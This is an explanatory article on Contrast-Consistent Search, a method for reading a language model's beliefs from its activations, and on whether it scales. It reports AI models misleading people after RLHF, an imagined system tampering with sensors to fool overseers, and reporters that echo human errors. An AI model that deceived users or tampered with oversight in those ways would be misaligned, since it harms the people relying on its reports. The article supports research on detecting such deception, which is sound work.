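# Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS): Reading a Language Model's Beliefs from Its Activations, and Whether the Method Scales

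## What problem is CCS meant to solve?

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) answers yes-no questions from a language model's activations, the vectors of numbers the model computes while it processes text, instead of from the words it outputs. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method. CCS trains a small classifier on the activations without correct answers, using instead the logical fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The method is sometimes misnamed "Contrastive Consistency Search" or, as on the *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project page of the AI research group EleutherAI, "Contrastive Consistent Search".

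When a model's output is unreliable and no person can check the answer, CCS is meant to find out what the model has learned about the world.

### Why a model's output can differ from what it encodes

Developers first train a language model to predict text that people have written. People write many false things, so the most likely continuation of a text is not always true, as EleutherAI points out. If a prompt reads like a forum thread in which everyone believes that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, the best prediction is another post that repeats the belief, even if the model has learned from medical texts that it is false. But an accurate textbook tends to stay accurate, so a model will predict its next sentence better if its activations track which claims are true. Training can therefore produce a model that encodes the right answer in its activations but outputs a wrong one.

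Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a later stage of training, adds another cause. People rate a model's outputs, and developers train the model to produce outputs that earn high ratings. When raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, both earn the same reward. Burns and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective rather than the model's abilities, and they infer that larger models alone will probably not fix it.

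*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how large the effect can be. The researchers had a model act as a shopping assistant and controlled what it was told about a feature the customer wanted. Before RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where its instructions showed that the feature was absent or undesirable. After RLHF aimed at user satisfaction, it did so in 67.9%. When the instructions didn't specify whether the product had the feature, unfounded claims that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The researchers also estimated the model's "belief" by asking it the question in multiple-choice form and measuring the probability of its first token. This estimate shifted much less than the claims did, and they concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth, not more confused about it. But the estimate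 is also based on the model's output, so the experiment shows a gap between two ways of asking and leaves open what a probe of the activations would have found.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported a related result with human judges working under time limits. After RLHF, the judges' approval of the model's answers rose by between 6.0% and 14.3%, depending on the task and the reward, while correctness barely improved. But according to ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the code for the reading-comprehension task cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. Under those conditions, a model can learn to sound right without being able to work out the correct answer. The critics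 repaired one of the experiments, also switching to a newer model, and accuracy rose during RLHF from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They dispute whether this experiment shows how strong that incentive is in ordinary training.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, introduced the general form of the problem, which is usually called ELK. Its main example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with an array of sensors and machinery too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system operates it for them. One part of the system, the predictor, takes in what the camera shows and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards.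 The system runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

Some of those sequences might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera, and still produce a reassuring video. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering somewhere in its computation. The system therefore contains information that the video doesn't show. The report calls this latent knowledge, and the task is to train the system to report it.

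An obvious approach is to add a second output, the "reporter", which answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Developers could train it on simple scenes, where people can be sure what happened, and hope that it stays honest on difficult ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both pass this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms.
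- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

The two reporters give identical answers on scenes that people judge correctly, so training on those scenes cannot favour the honest one. If the labels contain human mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The reporters disagree when tampering is too sophisticated for people to notice, which is the situation a reporter is meant to handle.

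Better data does not clearly solve this. A trusted person could tamper with the vault and label the result, which would catch a reporter that imitates a naive observer but not one that imitates the best-informed human observer possible. AI assistants could help people understand more, but a reporter could then imitate those better-informed people, and the problem would remain as long as the system's knowledge exceeds what the assistants can explain.

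Christiano and colleagues reach these conclusions through a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who describes a situation in which it would fail. A single coherent counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal. They set this strict standard because they fear that a method suited to human-level systems could fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving too little time to develop another. They want an approach that works for models of any size, whatever the model has learned.

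Burns and colleagues treat the same problem as an empirical one, asking whether a method recovers correct answers from existing models on existing questions most of the time. This is often called the average-case version of ELK. A method can then rely on regularities that trained networks happen to have, for instance that many meaningful properties of a text correspond to a simple direction in activation space. A breaker could easily describe a network without that regularity, and CCS would then lose the ELK game, but Burns cares whether real networks have it. However, a method that works on one generation of models may fail on the next. The 2022 experiments also left out models that lie on purpose, because the researchers knew of no suitable test for them.

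### Activations, probes and types of model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a vector of *d* numbers, with *d* typically in the hundreds or thousands. These vectors are called activations, or hidden states. Burns and colleagues usually take the last token's vector in the last layer as the model's representation of the whole text *x*, written φ(*x*).

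A probe is a small classifier that takes this vector as its input, while the model itself stays unchanged. A linear probe computes

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · φ(*x*) + *b*)

Here θ is a direction in activation space, *b* is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The value *p*(*x*) is used as the probability that the text is true. Supervised training adjusts θ and *b* to match the probe's answers to labels that give the correct answer for each example. Without labels, unsupervised training has to choose θ and *b* using some other property of the data. CCS uses a loss that is low when the probe gives confident and opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

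Supervised probes supply the best evidence that there is something for an unsupervised method to find. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well some scoring method ranks answers to a question about it:

*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores above the incorrect one) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

They then compare two kinds of score. External scores use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output tokens, including the probability of "True" when asked whether an answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe on the activations. On about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, the probe ranked answers better than every external score in all three models tested, each with seven to nine billion parameters. The average relative gap was 40%,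 ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above all the incorrect ones even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

*Inside-Out* concerns models that fail to output what they encode, without any pressure to answer falsely. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* adds such pressure, using models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the word "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, usually recovered the correct answer anyway. The experimenters trained these errors into the models, so the result doesn't show how often such errors arise otherwise. The most successful probes in both studies learned from labels. CCS tries to find the same information without labels.

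Principal component analysis (PCA), an older unsupervised method, also appears throughout the research on CCS. It finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. The first direction separates true texts from false ones if truth accounts for most of the variation, but it separates texts by topic or wording if that accounts for more.

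The design of the model matters as well, since it determines what an activation can contain:

| Type | How it processes text | Models that Burns and colleagues tested |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder-only | Reads the whole text at once, so each token's activations reflect the words on both sides of it; suited to classifying text or filling gaps | RoBERTa, DeBERTa |
| Encoder-decoder | Reads the input with one stack of layers and writes the output with another | T5, UnifiedQA, T0 |
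| Autoregressive | Reads from left to right and predicts each token from the earlier ones | GPT-J |

Current chat models are autoregressive, but GPT-J was the only autoregressive model among the original six. The first results therefore come mostly from model designs that few people now use for conversation.

### Why Burns wanted to avoid labels

People cannot label questions that they cannot answer. A supervised probe for such questions would have to learn from easier ones, where "true" and "what a person would call true" fit the labels equally well. This is the same difficulty as with the SmartVault reporter. Burns's alternative is to keep human judgement out of the training. An unsupervised method receives the same kind of input whether the question is "Are cats mammals?" or an open problem in physics. Researchers can therefore test it on questions with known answers, keep those answers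 hidden during training, and treat success as some evidence about how it would perform on questions beyond human knowledge. CCS also does not use the model's outputs, because a model trained on human text outputs roughly what a person would have written.

Even without human labels, CCS may pick up human opinion. A model trained on human text may encode what people would say as readily as what is true, and Burns acknowledged that CCS might find the wrong one. CCS also has more in common with supervised methods than this argument suggests, because both need truth to be fairly simple to read from the activations. If it is, a simple probe trained on easy labelled questions also has a good chance of working on hard ones. The clearest advantage of training without labels may then be that any existing labels can be used to test the result independently.

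### Two meanings of "scale"

The question of whether CCS scales can mean two things. One is whether it works on models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with access to models of different sizes can test this by running CCS on each and comparing its answers with an answer key. The other is whether it works on questions that no human can check. These questions have no answer key, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as experiments that withhold information from the people judging a model.

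Discussions of ELK tend to combine scaling to larger models with scaling to questions people can't answer reliably, on the expectation that larger models will know more than people do. But success at one does not establish success at the other. A larger model might encode the human consensus more cleanly, which would raise CCS's accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, but the same probe could still return the consensus on questions where people are wrong. Burns and colleagues tested their six models on tasks people can do, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews and answering short factual questions. Their results bear on questions people can't answer reliably only if, as Burns argues, an unsupervised method treats both kinds of question alike.

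## How does CCS work, step by step?

CCS starts with a set of several hundred yes-no questions. Suppose one of them is "Are cats mammals?"

### Building a contrast pair

The first step is to write the question out twice, once with each answer:

- *x*⁺: "Are cats mammals? Yes"
- *x*⁻: "Are cats mammals? No"

The two texts differ only in the answer, and exactly one of them is true. Anything they share, such as the topic or the length of the question, adds roughly the same amount to a linear probe's score for both. To give them opposite probabilities, the probe has to use something that changes with the answer.

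Burns and colleagues required only that the two answers cannot both be correct. For film reviews, they used "Positive" and "Negative". For encyclopedia entries on fourteen topics, they paired the right topic with a randomly chosen wrong one and asked which of the two fitted. They needed the correct labels to build these pairs, since otherwise both options could have been wrong, but they did not give the labels to the probe. They also worded each dataset's questions in eight to thirteen ways so that the results would depend less on any one phrasing.

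### Extracting and centring the activations

The model processes each text separately, and the experimenter records the last token's activations, φ(*x*⁺) and φ(*x*⁻). In an autoregressive model such as GPT-J, the tokens before the answer have the same activations in both texts, because the model has not yet reached the word that differs.

In an encoder-decoder model, CCS can use activations from either the encoder or the decoder. To get the encoder's activations, Burns and colleagues put the question and answer into the encoder and gave the decoder an empty string. To get the decoder's, they put the question into the encoder and the answer into the decoder. They generally used whichever gave the lower CCS loss, which was the encoder for T5 and UnifiedQA and the decoder for T0.

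The two vectors differ in two obvious ways. One text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and one is true while the other is false. CCS is meant to find the second difference, so the next step removes as much of the first as possible. It computes the mean of all the "Yes" vectors, μ⁺, and the mean of all the "No" vectors, μ⁻, and subtracts each from its own group:

φ̃(*x*⁺) = φ(*x*⁺) − μ⁺

φ̃(*x*⁻) = φ(*x*⁻) − μ⁻

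To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose that ending with "Yes" adds 10 to a text's score along some direction, being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. The set contains one other question, "Are sharks mammals?", whose right answer is "No".

| Text | Score before | Mean of its group | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? Yes | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Are sharks mammals? Yes | 9 | 10 | −1 |
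| Are cats mammals? No | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Are sharks mammals? No | 1 | 0 | +1 |

Before the subtraction, the scores mainly separate "Yes" from "No". Afterwards, both true texts score +1 and both false texts score −1.

Without this step, a probe could output 1 for every text ending with "Yes" and 0 for every text ending with "No". Its outputs for each pair would be confident and opposite, which is all that the CCS loss requires, but it would answer "Yes" to every question. However, subtracting the means removes only the average effect of the word. If "Yes" changes the activations more after some questions than after others, some of the difference remains. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, therefore describe the "Yes"/"No" feature as only partly removed.

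Centring also requires each answer to be correct for some of the questions. If "Yes" were correct for every question in the set, the true texts would be exactly the ones ending with "Yes", and subtracting the means would remove the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between "Yes" and "No". Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets so that each answer was correct equally often. Researchers could not check that balance for questions that nobody can answer.

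The means depend on the kind of question and its wording, so Burns and colleagues computed them separately for each wording. When they tested a probe on a dataset it was not trained on, they also computed separate means for that dataset. Using a trained probe on a new kind of question this way requires a batch of such questions, but no labels.

### The two parts of the loss

CCS applies a linear probe to the centred vectors:

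*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · φ̃(*x*) + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, 2.2 becomes about 0.9, and −1.4 becomes about 0.2. Suppose a partly trained probe gives 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". One probability is above 0.5 and the other is below it, as they should be, but they add up to 1.1 instead of 1.

For each pair, CCS measures two faults:

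*L*(consistency) = [*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]²

*L*(confidence) = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻)}²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The confidence term is zero when the lower of the two is zero. The CCS loss adds them together and averages the result over all *n* pairs:

*L*(CCS) = (1/*n*) Σ [*L*(consistency) + *L*(confidence)]

For the cat question, the consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. Other pairs of probabilities show how the two terms work together:

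| *p* of "Yes" text | *p* of "No" text | Consistency | Confidence | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Neither term is enough alone. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every text is consistent, because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to one, but it doesn't separate true texts from false ones. A probe that outputs 0 for every text has no confidence loss, but it rates both "Yes" and "No" as false.

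Burns and colleagues also interpret the confidence term as a rule of logic, the law of excluded middle, under which every statement is either true or false. The term is weaker than that law because it only pushes the lower of the two probabilities towards zero, and the consistency term is needed to push the other towards one.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that the confidence term does more than prevent answers of 0.5. They trained probes on Llama-2-7b with one term removed at a time, using five datasets on which the full method reached 87% to 100% accuracy. Average accuracy was still between 81% and 100% with only the confidence term, but fell to between 60% and 70% with only the consistency term. They then ruled out the 0.5 solution without using the confidence term, by fixing the length of θ and excluding directions along which the training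 activations do not vary. Accuracy with the consistency term alone remained between 58% and 74%.

Schouten and Bloem explain that a pair can look consistent just because the activations barely vary along a direction. Every score is then close to zero, so every probability is close to 0.5 and every pair adds up to about one. The confidence term moves the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, where pairs are less likely to be consistent by accident. But their experiment does not show that the confidence term would be enough for the original probe, because they left out the constant *b*. Without *b*, scores computed from centred activations average zero, so their probe could not output 0 for every text, whereas the original probe can if *b* becomes very negative.

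### The best uninformative probe

A probe that ignores the text has to output the same probability, *k*, for everything. Its loss on every pair is

(2*k* − 1)² + *k*² = 5*k*² − 4*k* + 1

This loss is lowest at *k* = 0.4, where it equals 0.2. A probe with a loss above 0.2 therefore does worse, by CCS's measure, than one that has learned nothing about the questions.

There is no good reason for the best uninformative answer to be 0.4 instead of 0.5. Some movement away from 0.5 is understandable, since the loss rewards confidence, but a constant 0.6 should then do equally well. Its loss is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40, twice as high. Farquhar and colleagues trace this downward bias to the confidence term, which checks for probabilities near 0 and ignores probabilities near 1. They corrected it by checking both ends:

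*L*(symmetric confidence) = min{*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻), 1 − *p*(*x*⁺), 1 − *p*(*x*⁻)}²

With this symmetrised loss, constant outputs of 0.4 and 0.6 both score 0.2. The correction also affects informative probes. The probability pairs (0.9, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.1) support "Yes" equally strongly, and both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. The original loss is 0.05 for the first pair but only 0.02 for the second, while the symmetrised loss is 0.02 for both. Farquhar and colleagues used the corrected version in all their experiments, as did Schouten and Bloem.

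### Training the probe

Burns and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each dataset, except one that had only 500, and trained on 60% of them. Training starts from a random vector of length one and repeatedly adjusts θ and *b* to reduce the loss. They made 1,000 passes over the data with AdamW, a standard optimiser, at a learning rate of 0.01. They repeated this from ten random starts and kept the run with the lowest loss, which requires no labels because the loss does not depend on them.

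A probe's accuracy can depend heavily on its random starting point. Schouten and Bloem trained probes from 30 random starts on each of nine datasets. Every probe reached 100% accuracy on a dataset of simple comparisons, but accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% on SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. Farquhar and colleagues reported results from all 50 of their random starts to measure how robust the method was. Their CCS figures therefore describe a typical run, whereas Burns and colleagues reported the run with the lowest loss.

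The probe also has many parameters relative to the amount of training data. It has 1,025 parameters for UnifiedQA, whose activations have 1,024 dimensions, and most training sets contained 600 questions, each in several wordings. AdamW's weight decay limits overfitting by pulling θ towards zero. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports that without weight decay, the loss on new questions was much worse and accuracy was somewhat lower.

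Weight decay makes the scale of the activations matter too. If they are small, θ has to be large to produce confident probabilities, and weight decay discourages large θ. Burns and colleagues rescaled the activations after centring them but described this as inessential. *Bugs of the Initial Release of CCS*, an unsigned set of notes, instead describes scaling as important with even slight regularisation, such as weight decay.

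According to the same notes, the public repository differed from the published description. It left out the sigmoid, without which the outputs are not probabilities, and did not rescale by default. Roger identifies a separate archive as the code behind the published experiments and does not list a missing sigmoid there. For GPT-J, however, the notes report that the archived code added a space and an end-of-text marker after the answer, so the last token was the marker instead of "Yes" or "No". This is a reason for some caution about the results for GPT-J, the only autoregressive model in the original study.

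### From two probabilities to one answer

After training, the probe provides two estimates that the answer is "Yes": *p*(*x*⁺), and one minus *p*(*x*⁻). CCS averages them:

*p̃*(*q*) = ½ [*p*(*x*⁺) + (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]

For the cat question, this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85. If high values mean "true", CCS answers "Yes" whenever the average is above 0.5.

The average is above 0.5 exactly when *p*(*x*⁺) is larger than *p*(*x*⁻). Since the sigmoid always rises with the score, this happens exactly when

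θ · [φ̃(*x*⁺) − φ̃(*x*⁻)] > 0

The constant *b* and the length of θ have cancelled out. They affect training, but the final answer depends only on the probe's direction and the difference between the two activation vectors. PCA on differences uses these same differences.

A probe can therefore answer correctly even when its probabilities are very poor. If it gave 0.95 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.90 to "Are cats mammals? No", it would rate two contradictory texts as almost certainly true. The loss would be about 1.53, but the average would be 0.525, so the answer would still be "Yes".

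Roger found that something like this happens in practice. On questions outside the training set, probes often rated both answers true or both false, and the loss was sometimes higher than the 0.2 that a constant probe gets, although accuracy stayed high. The histogram at the start of the original paper, which shows clearly separated answers, came from the training questions. In a reply to Roger's post, Burns accepted this point but said accuracy matters much more than loss. He regards CCS as a way to sort texts into two groups, and since it needs no labels, the training set could include even questions whose answers no human knows.

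His reply reasonably defends the answers CCS gives, but it doesn't justify treating an output of 0.85 as the model's degree of belief. Burns and colleagues list calibrating the probabilities, so that they match how often the answers are right, as future work.

### Which group is the true one?

If the probabilities for the cat question are swapped, so that the "Yes" text gets 0.2 and the "No" text gets 0.9, the loss is still 0.05. But the average falls from 0.85 to 0.15, and the answer changes from "Yes" to "No". The loss therefore can't be used to tell which answer is right. A probe that classifies every text correctly and one that classifies every text incorrectly can both reach a loss of zero. This problem is called the sign ambiguity because reversing the sign of θ swaps the texts classified as true with those classified as false.

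With the symmetrised loss, the ambiguity is exact because reversing the signs of both θ and *b* turns each probability *p* into 1 − *p* without changing the loss of any probe. The original loss can differ slightly between a probe and its reversed version, but only because of the loss's downward bias, which is unrelated to truth.

In their experiments, Burns and colleagues used the test labels to choose the sign. They calculated accuracy on the test set under both labelings and reported the higher figure, so a probe that was right 30% of the time counted as 70% accurate. As Roger points out, this takes one bit of information from the test labels, and it means that 50% is no longer the right baseline for chance. For independent random guesses on 400 questions, the better labeling averages only about 52%. The effect can be much larger for an untrained probe, because its errors are not independent.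 A random direction may happen to put most of the true texts on one side, and choosing the better labeling then gives high accuracy whichever side that is.

A person could also choose the sign by checking questions with known answers, for example by labelling the group that contains "Are cats mammals? Yes" as true. This takes very little supervision, though the method is then not completely unsupervised. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025), a software package for CCS, handles the ambiguity with Platt scaling, which multiplies the probe's score by one fitted number and adds another. A negative multiplier reverses the answers. Platt scaling normally fits these numbers to labelled examples, in which case it also relies on some supervision.

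Burns and colleagues describe a way to find the sign without labels in an appendix. Negation cannot settle it, because it treats truth and falsehood symmetrically: negating either one gives the other. The word "and" is different, since a true statement joined to a false one always gives a false statement. The procedure uses this asymmetry:

1. Run CCS and choose two statements from different groups, such as "Cats are mammals" and "Sharks are mammals". One must be true and the other false, but CCS doesn't show which.
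2. Join them with "and". "Cats are mammals and sharks are mammals" must be false, whichever part is the false one.
3. See which group the probe puts the joined statement in. That group is the false one.

Joining the statements with "or" provides a check, because the result must be true and should fall into the other group.

The procedure works only if CCS sorted the original statements correctly, the model can evaluate the longer joined statements, and the probe works on them despite having learned from simpler texts. Comparing many pairs and taking the majority result would reduce the effect of individual mistakes, but it would not show whether the groups represent truth. If they followed some other property, the probe would still assign the joined statements to a group, and the procedure would still label one group "false". Burns and colleagues presented the procedure as possible in principle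 and did not use it for their reported accuracies. Bashkansky and colleagues (2023) later implemented the idea in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*.

### What CCS needs from the model

CCS can work only if the model's activations contain a direction that separates true texts from false ones. If a supervised probe with all the correct labels could not find such a direction, CCS could not either. Burns and colleagues therefore conclude that the model must be able to evaluate whether the statement is true, and must actually do so while processing the text.

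A model could meet the first condition without meeting the second. Given "Is 22 + 59 = 237? Yes", a model may be able to add the two numbers but process the text without doing so, especially if the sum does not help it predict what comes next. Its activations would then not represent whether the answer is correct, so a probe could not read this from them. Burns and colleagues say it is unclear exactly when the two conditions hold.

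Roger's experiments with GPT-J suggest that meeting both conditions may still not be enough. He added a short phrase after the answer, such as "That's right!", so that the last token no longer belonged to the answer. The accuracy of CCS on the last layer sometimes fell sharply, but a probe trained with labels on the same activations still worked well, so the information was there and CCS failed to find it. CCS did better with activations from eight layers earlier. Roger's tentative explanation is that an autoregressive model's last layer keeps mainly what helps to predict the next token, so information about whether the preceding statement is true is easier to find in earlier layers.

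## How well did CCS do in its first experiments?

CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, averaged over five language models and ten sets of questions. This was slightly better than choosing the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability, which gave 67.2% after correcting for any bias towards one answer. It was much worse than a probe trained on the correct labels, which gave 83.7%.

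### The questions and the baselines

Burns and colleagues built their ten datasets from standard benchmarks, turning each into a choice between two answers:

| Task | Datasets | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB, Amazon | Is this review positive or negative? |
| Topic | AG News, DBpedia-14 | Which of two topics fits this text? |
| Inference | RTE, QNLI | Does one text imply another, or contain the answer to a question? |
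| Completion | COPA, Story Cloze | Which cause, effect or ending is more likely? |
| Question answering | BoolQ | A yes-no question |
| Common sense | PIQA | Which of two solutions to a practical problem works? |

In the six sentiment, topic and inference datasets, the prompt contains the text that the question is about. "True" means that a label fits that text, for example that "positive" is the right label for a favourable review. Results on these datasets therefore provide little evidence about whether CCS can recover facts that a model has learned about the world.

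The 60/40 split between training and testing left 3,800 different test questions. With about nine wordings per question and five models, that makes roughly 180,000 scored answers.

The simplest baseline was zero-shot accuracy, measured by taking the answer whose tokens had the higher average log probability. Models are often biased toward one answer whatever the question, so Burns and colleagues also used a calibrated version. If a model picks "Yes" for 80% of the questions, calibration raises the threshold for "Yes" until the model gives each answer half the time. This helps because the datasets are balanced. The supervised ceiling was a linear probe, trained by logistic regression on the correct labels for each dataset.

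RoBERTa and DeBERTa cannot easily answer questions directly, so Burns and colleagues created a zero-shot baseline by fine-tuning both on MNLI, a labelled inference dataset that was not among the ten test datasets. They then ran CCS on the same fine-tuned models. UnifiedQA had also been trained on labelled questions, including those in BoolQ. "Without supervision" therefore describes only how they trained the probe, since several of the models had already been trained on labelled examples of similar tasks.

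### Accuracy model by model

All figures are percentages, averaged over datasets and wordings. The last column gives the difference between CCS and calibrated zero-shot in percentage points.

| Model | Zero-shot | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised ceiling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1 | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 | −2.2 |
| DeBERTa | 68.6 | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 | +2.2 |
| GPT-J | 53.2 | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 | +5.7 |
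| T5 | 55.4 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 | +12.7 |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8 | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 | +1.7 |
| Mean of these five | 62.8 | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 | +4.0 |
| T0 (left out of the mean) | 87.9 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 90.5 | −12.9 |

Burns and colleagues left T0 out of the average because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets (all but RTE), including some of the test questions. Its zero-shot accuracy is therefore too high for a fair comparison. Including T0 would have cut the average gain from 4.0 points to 1.2.

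But the inflated baseline doesn't explain why CCS did so badly on T0. The supervised probe reached 90.5%, so a linear probe could extract many answers from T0's activations that CCS missed. Training a single CCS probe on all ten datasets together raised its accuracy on T0 to 84.8%, but raised the mean for the other five models by only 0.3 points, which Burns and colleagues regard as insignificant.

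The average gain depends heavily on T5 and falls to about 1.9 points without it. Burns and colleagues report that the four-point gain is statistically significant, with a standard error of at most 0.8 points, but that figure covers only the uncertainty from sampling 3,800 questions. The choice of models is a larger source of uncertainty. Treating the five models as a sample of possible models gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the average gain. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that CCS beat zero-shot on these models than that it has a general advantage of four points.

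CCS was also less sensitive to wording than calibrated zero-shot. The standard deviation of its accuracy across wordings of the same dataset averaged 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot. This is probably partly because Burns and colleagues trained each probe on all the wordings of a dataset at once.

### How much of the gap did CCS close?

Another way to judge CCS is to ask how far it moves from the zero-shot baseline towards the supervised ceiling. The answer depends on which baseline is used:

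- From calibrated zero-shot: (71.2 − 67.2) / (83.7 − 67.2) = 4.0 / 16.5, or about 24%
- From uncalibrated zero-shot: (71.2 − 62.8) / (83.7 − 62.8) = 8.4 / 20.9, or about 40%

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the report that introduced ELK, summarised the result as covering about half of the gap. His estimate is somewhat generous even with the weaker baseline. Only T5 comes close to half, at 49%, when the gap is measured from calibrated zero-shot.

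Christiano was cautious about what the remaining gap means, because some of the supervised probe's advantage may come from learning what a dataset's compilers meant by the task, such as how strong an implication has to be to count as "Yes". The supervised ceiling is therefore an uncertain measure of how much the model knew before anyone trained a probe. If the supervised probe recovered only the model's honest answers, the gap would mean that CCS misses a large share of them, which would count against the method.

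He was also unsurprised that CCS could match zero-shot accuracy. A model computes its output from its activations, so the activations are likely to contain a simple feature that closely resembles the output. A method that finds this feature will score about as well as zero-shot without uncovering any knowledge that is missing from the model's output. On this view, only the improvement over zero-shot is evidence of latent knowledge, and that improvement was small.

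Burns agreed that such a feature was to be expected, but he would have thought that finding it required labels. The two positions are compatible, because CCS can be surprisingly successful as an unsupervised method and still provide only weak evidence that models contain knowledge they don't output.

Robert Huben, who reviewed the work soon after it appeared, objected that 71% accuracy is far too low to rely on for anything important. He also questioned the baseline. Asking a model to reason step by step, or describing it as an expert that answers correctly, can improve its output, so a better prompt might have removed CCS's four-point advantage. Burns and colleagues did not test this. Huben still thought CCS would have been just as interesting with no gain in accuracy, because it works so differently from prompting, and he expected a first attempt to leave room for improvement.

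### Choosing the sign on the test questions

Burns and colleagues chose whichever sign gave CCS the higher accuracy on each test set, so its accuracy cannot fall below 50%, while zero-shot accuracy can.

Suppose a method scores 40%, 45%, 55% and 60% on four test sets. Its average is 50%, which is no better than chance. If the experimenter can reverse all the answers on any test set, the first two scores become 60% and 55%, and the average rises to 57.5%, even though the method has learned nothing more about the questions.

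Burns and colleagues did not report results with the sign fixed in advance, so the size of this advantage is unknown. It should matter least where CCS did well. If a probe sorts 82% of questions correctly and its errors are independent, a majority vote on five labelled questions would pick the right sign about 96% of the time. For a probe that sorts only 55% correctly, the vote would be right about 59% of the time. The results for UnifiedQA would therefore probably change little under a fairer procedure. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-J, both about 62%, are more doubtful, because an average that low probably includes datasets on which the probe was close to chance.

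A better comparison for CCS would be a probe whose answers can also be reversed. Roger later compared the two in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Untrained probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, though CCS still did better.

### The misleading prefix

Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS would still give correct answers when they tried to make the models' outputs worse. They put seven questions with absurd answers before each test question. One answer placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon, and another gave 42 as the square root of banana. This should make wrong answers more likely, because a model tends to continue a text in the way it began.

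| Model | Calibrated zero-shot, without → with prefix | CCS, without → with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 → 65.6 | 62.1 → 62.2 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 → 75.5 | 78.5 → 75.4 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 → 59.2 | 61.7 → 61.2 |
| T5 | 58.8 → 56.0 | 71.5 → 73.2 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 → 70.9 | 82.1 → 83.8 |
| T0 | 90.5 → 88.2 | 77.6 → 75.0 |

With UnifiedQA, the misleading prefix had the effect Burns and colleagues had hoped for: zero-shot accuracy fell by 9.5 points, while CCS accuracy rose by 1.7. But the prefix had little effect on the outputs of the other five models, and GPT-J's even improved. With DeBERTa, CCS lost 3.1 points and zero-shot only 0.8. Huben pointed out that the prefix can't show CCS is robust on the five models it failed to mislead.

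It is also unclear whether the prefix misled UnifiedQA. Burns and colleagues report in a footnote that a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unlike the text the model was trained on. They also found that UnifiedQA's most probable tokens on the film reviews were "positive" and "negative" without the prefix, but included many numbers and unrelated words with it. They interpret this as some evidence that the model was imitating the prefix's absurd answers, several of which were numbers. But a number is an irrelevant answer to a question about sentiment rather than a false one, so distraction explains the result at least as well.

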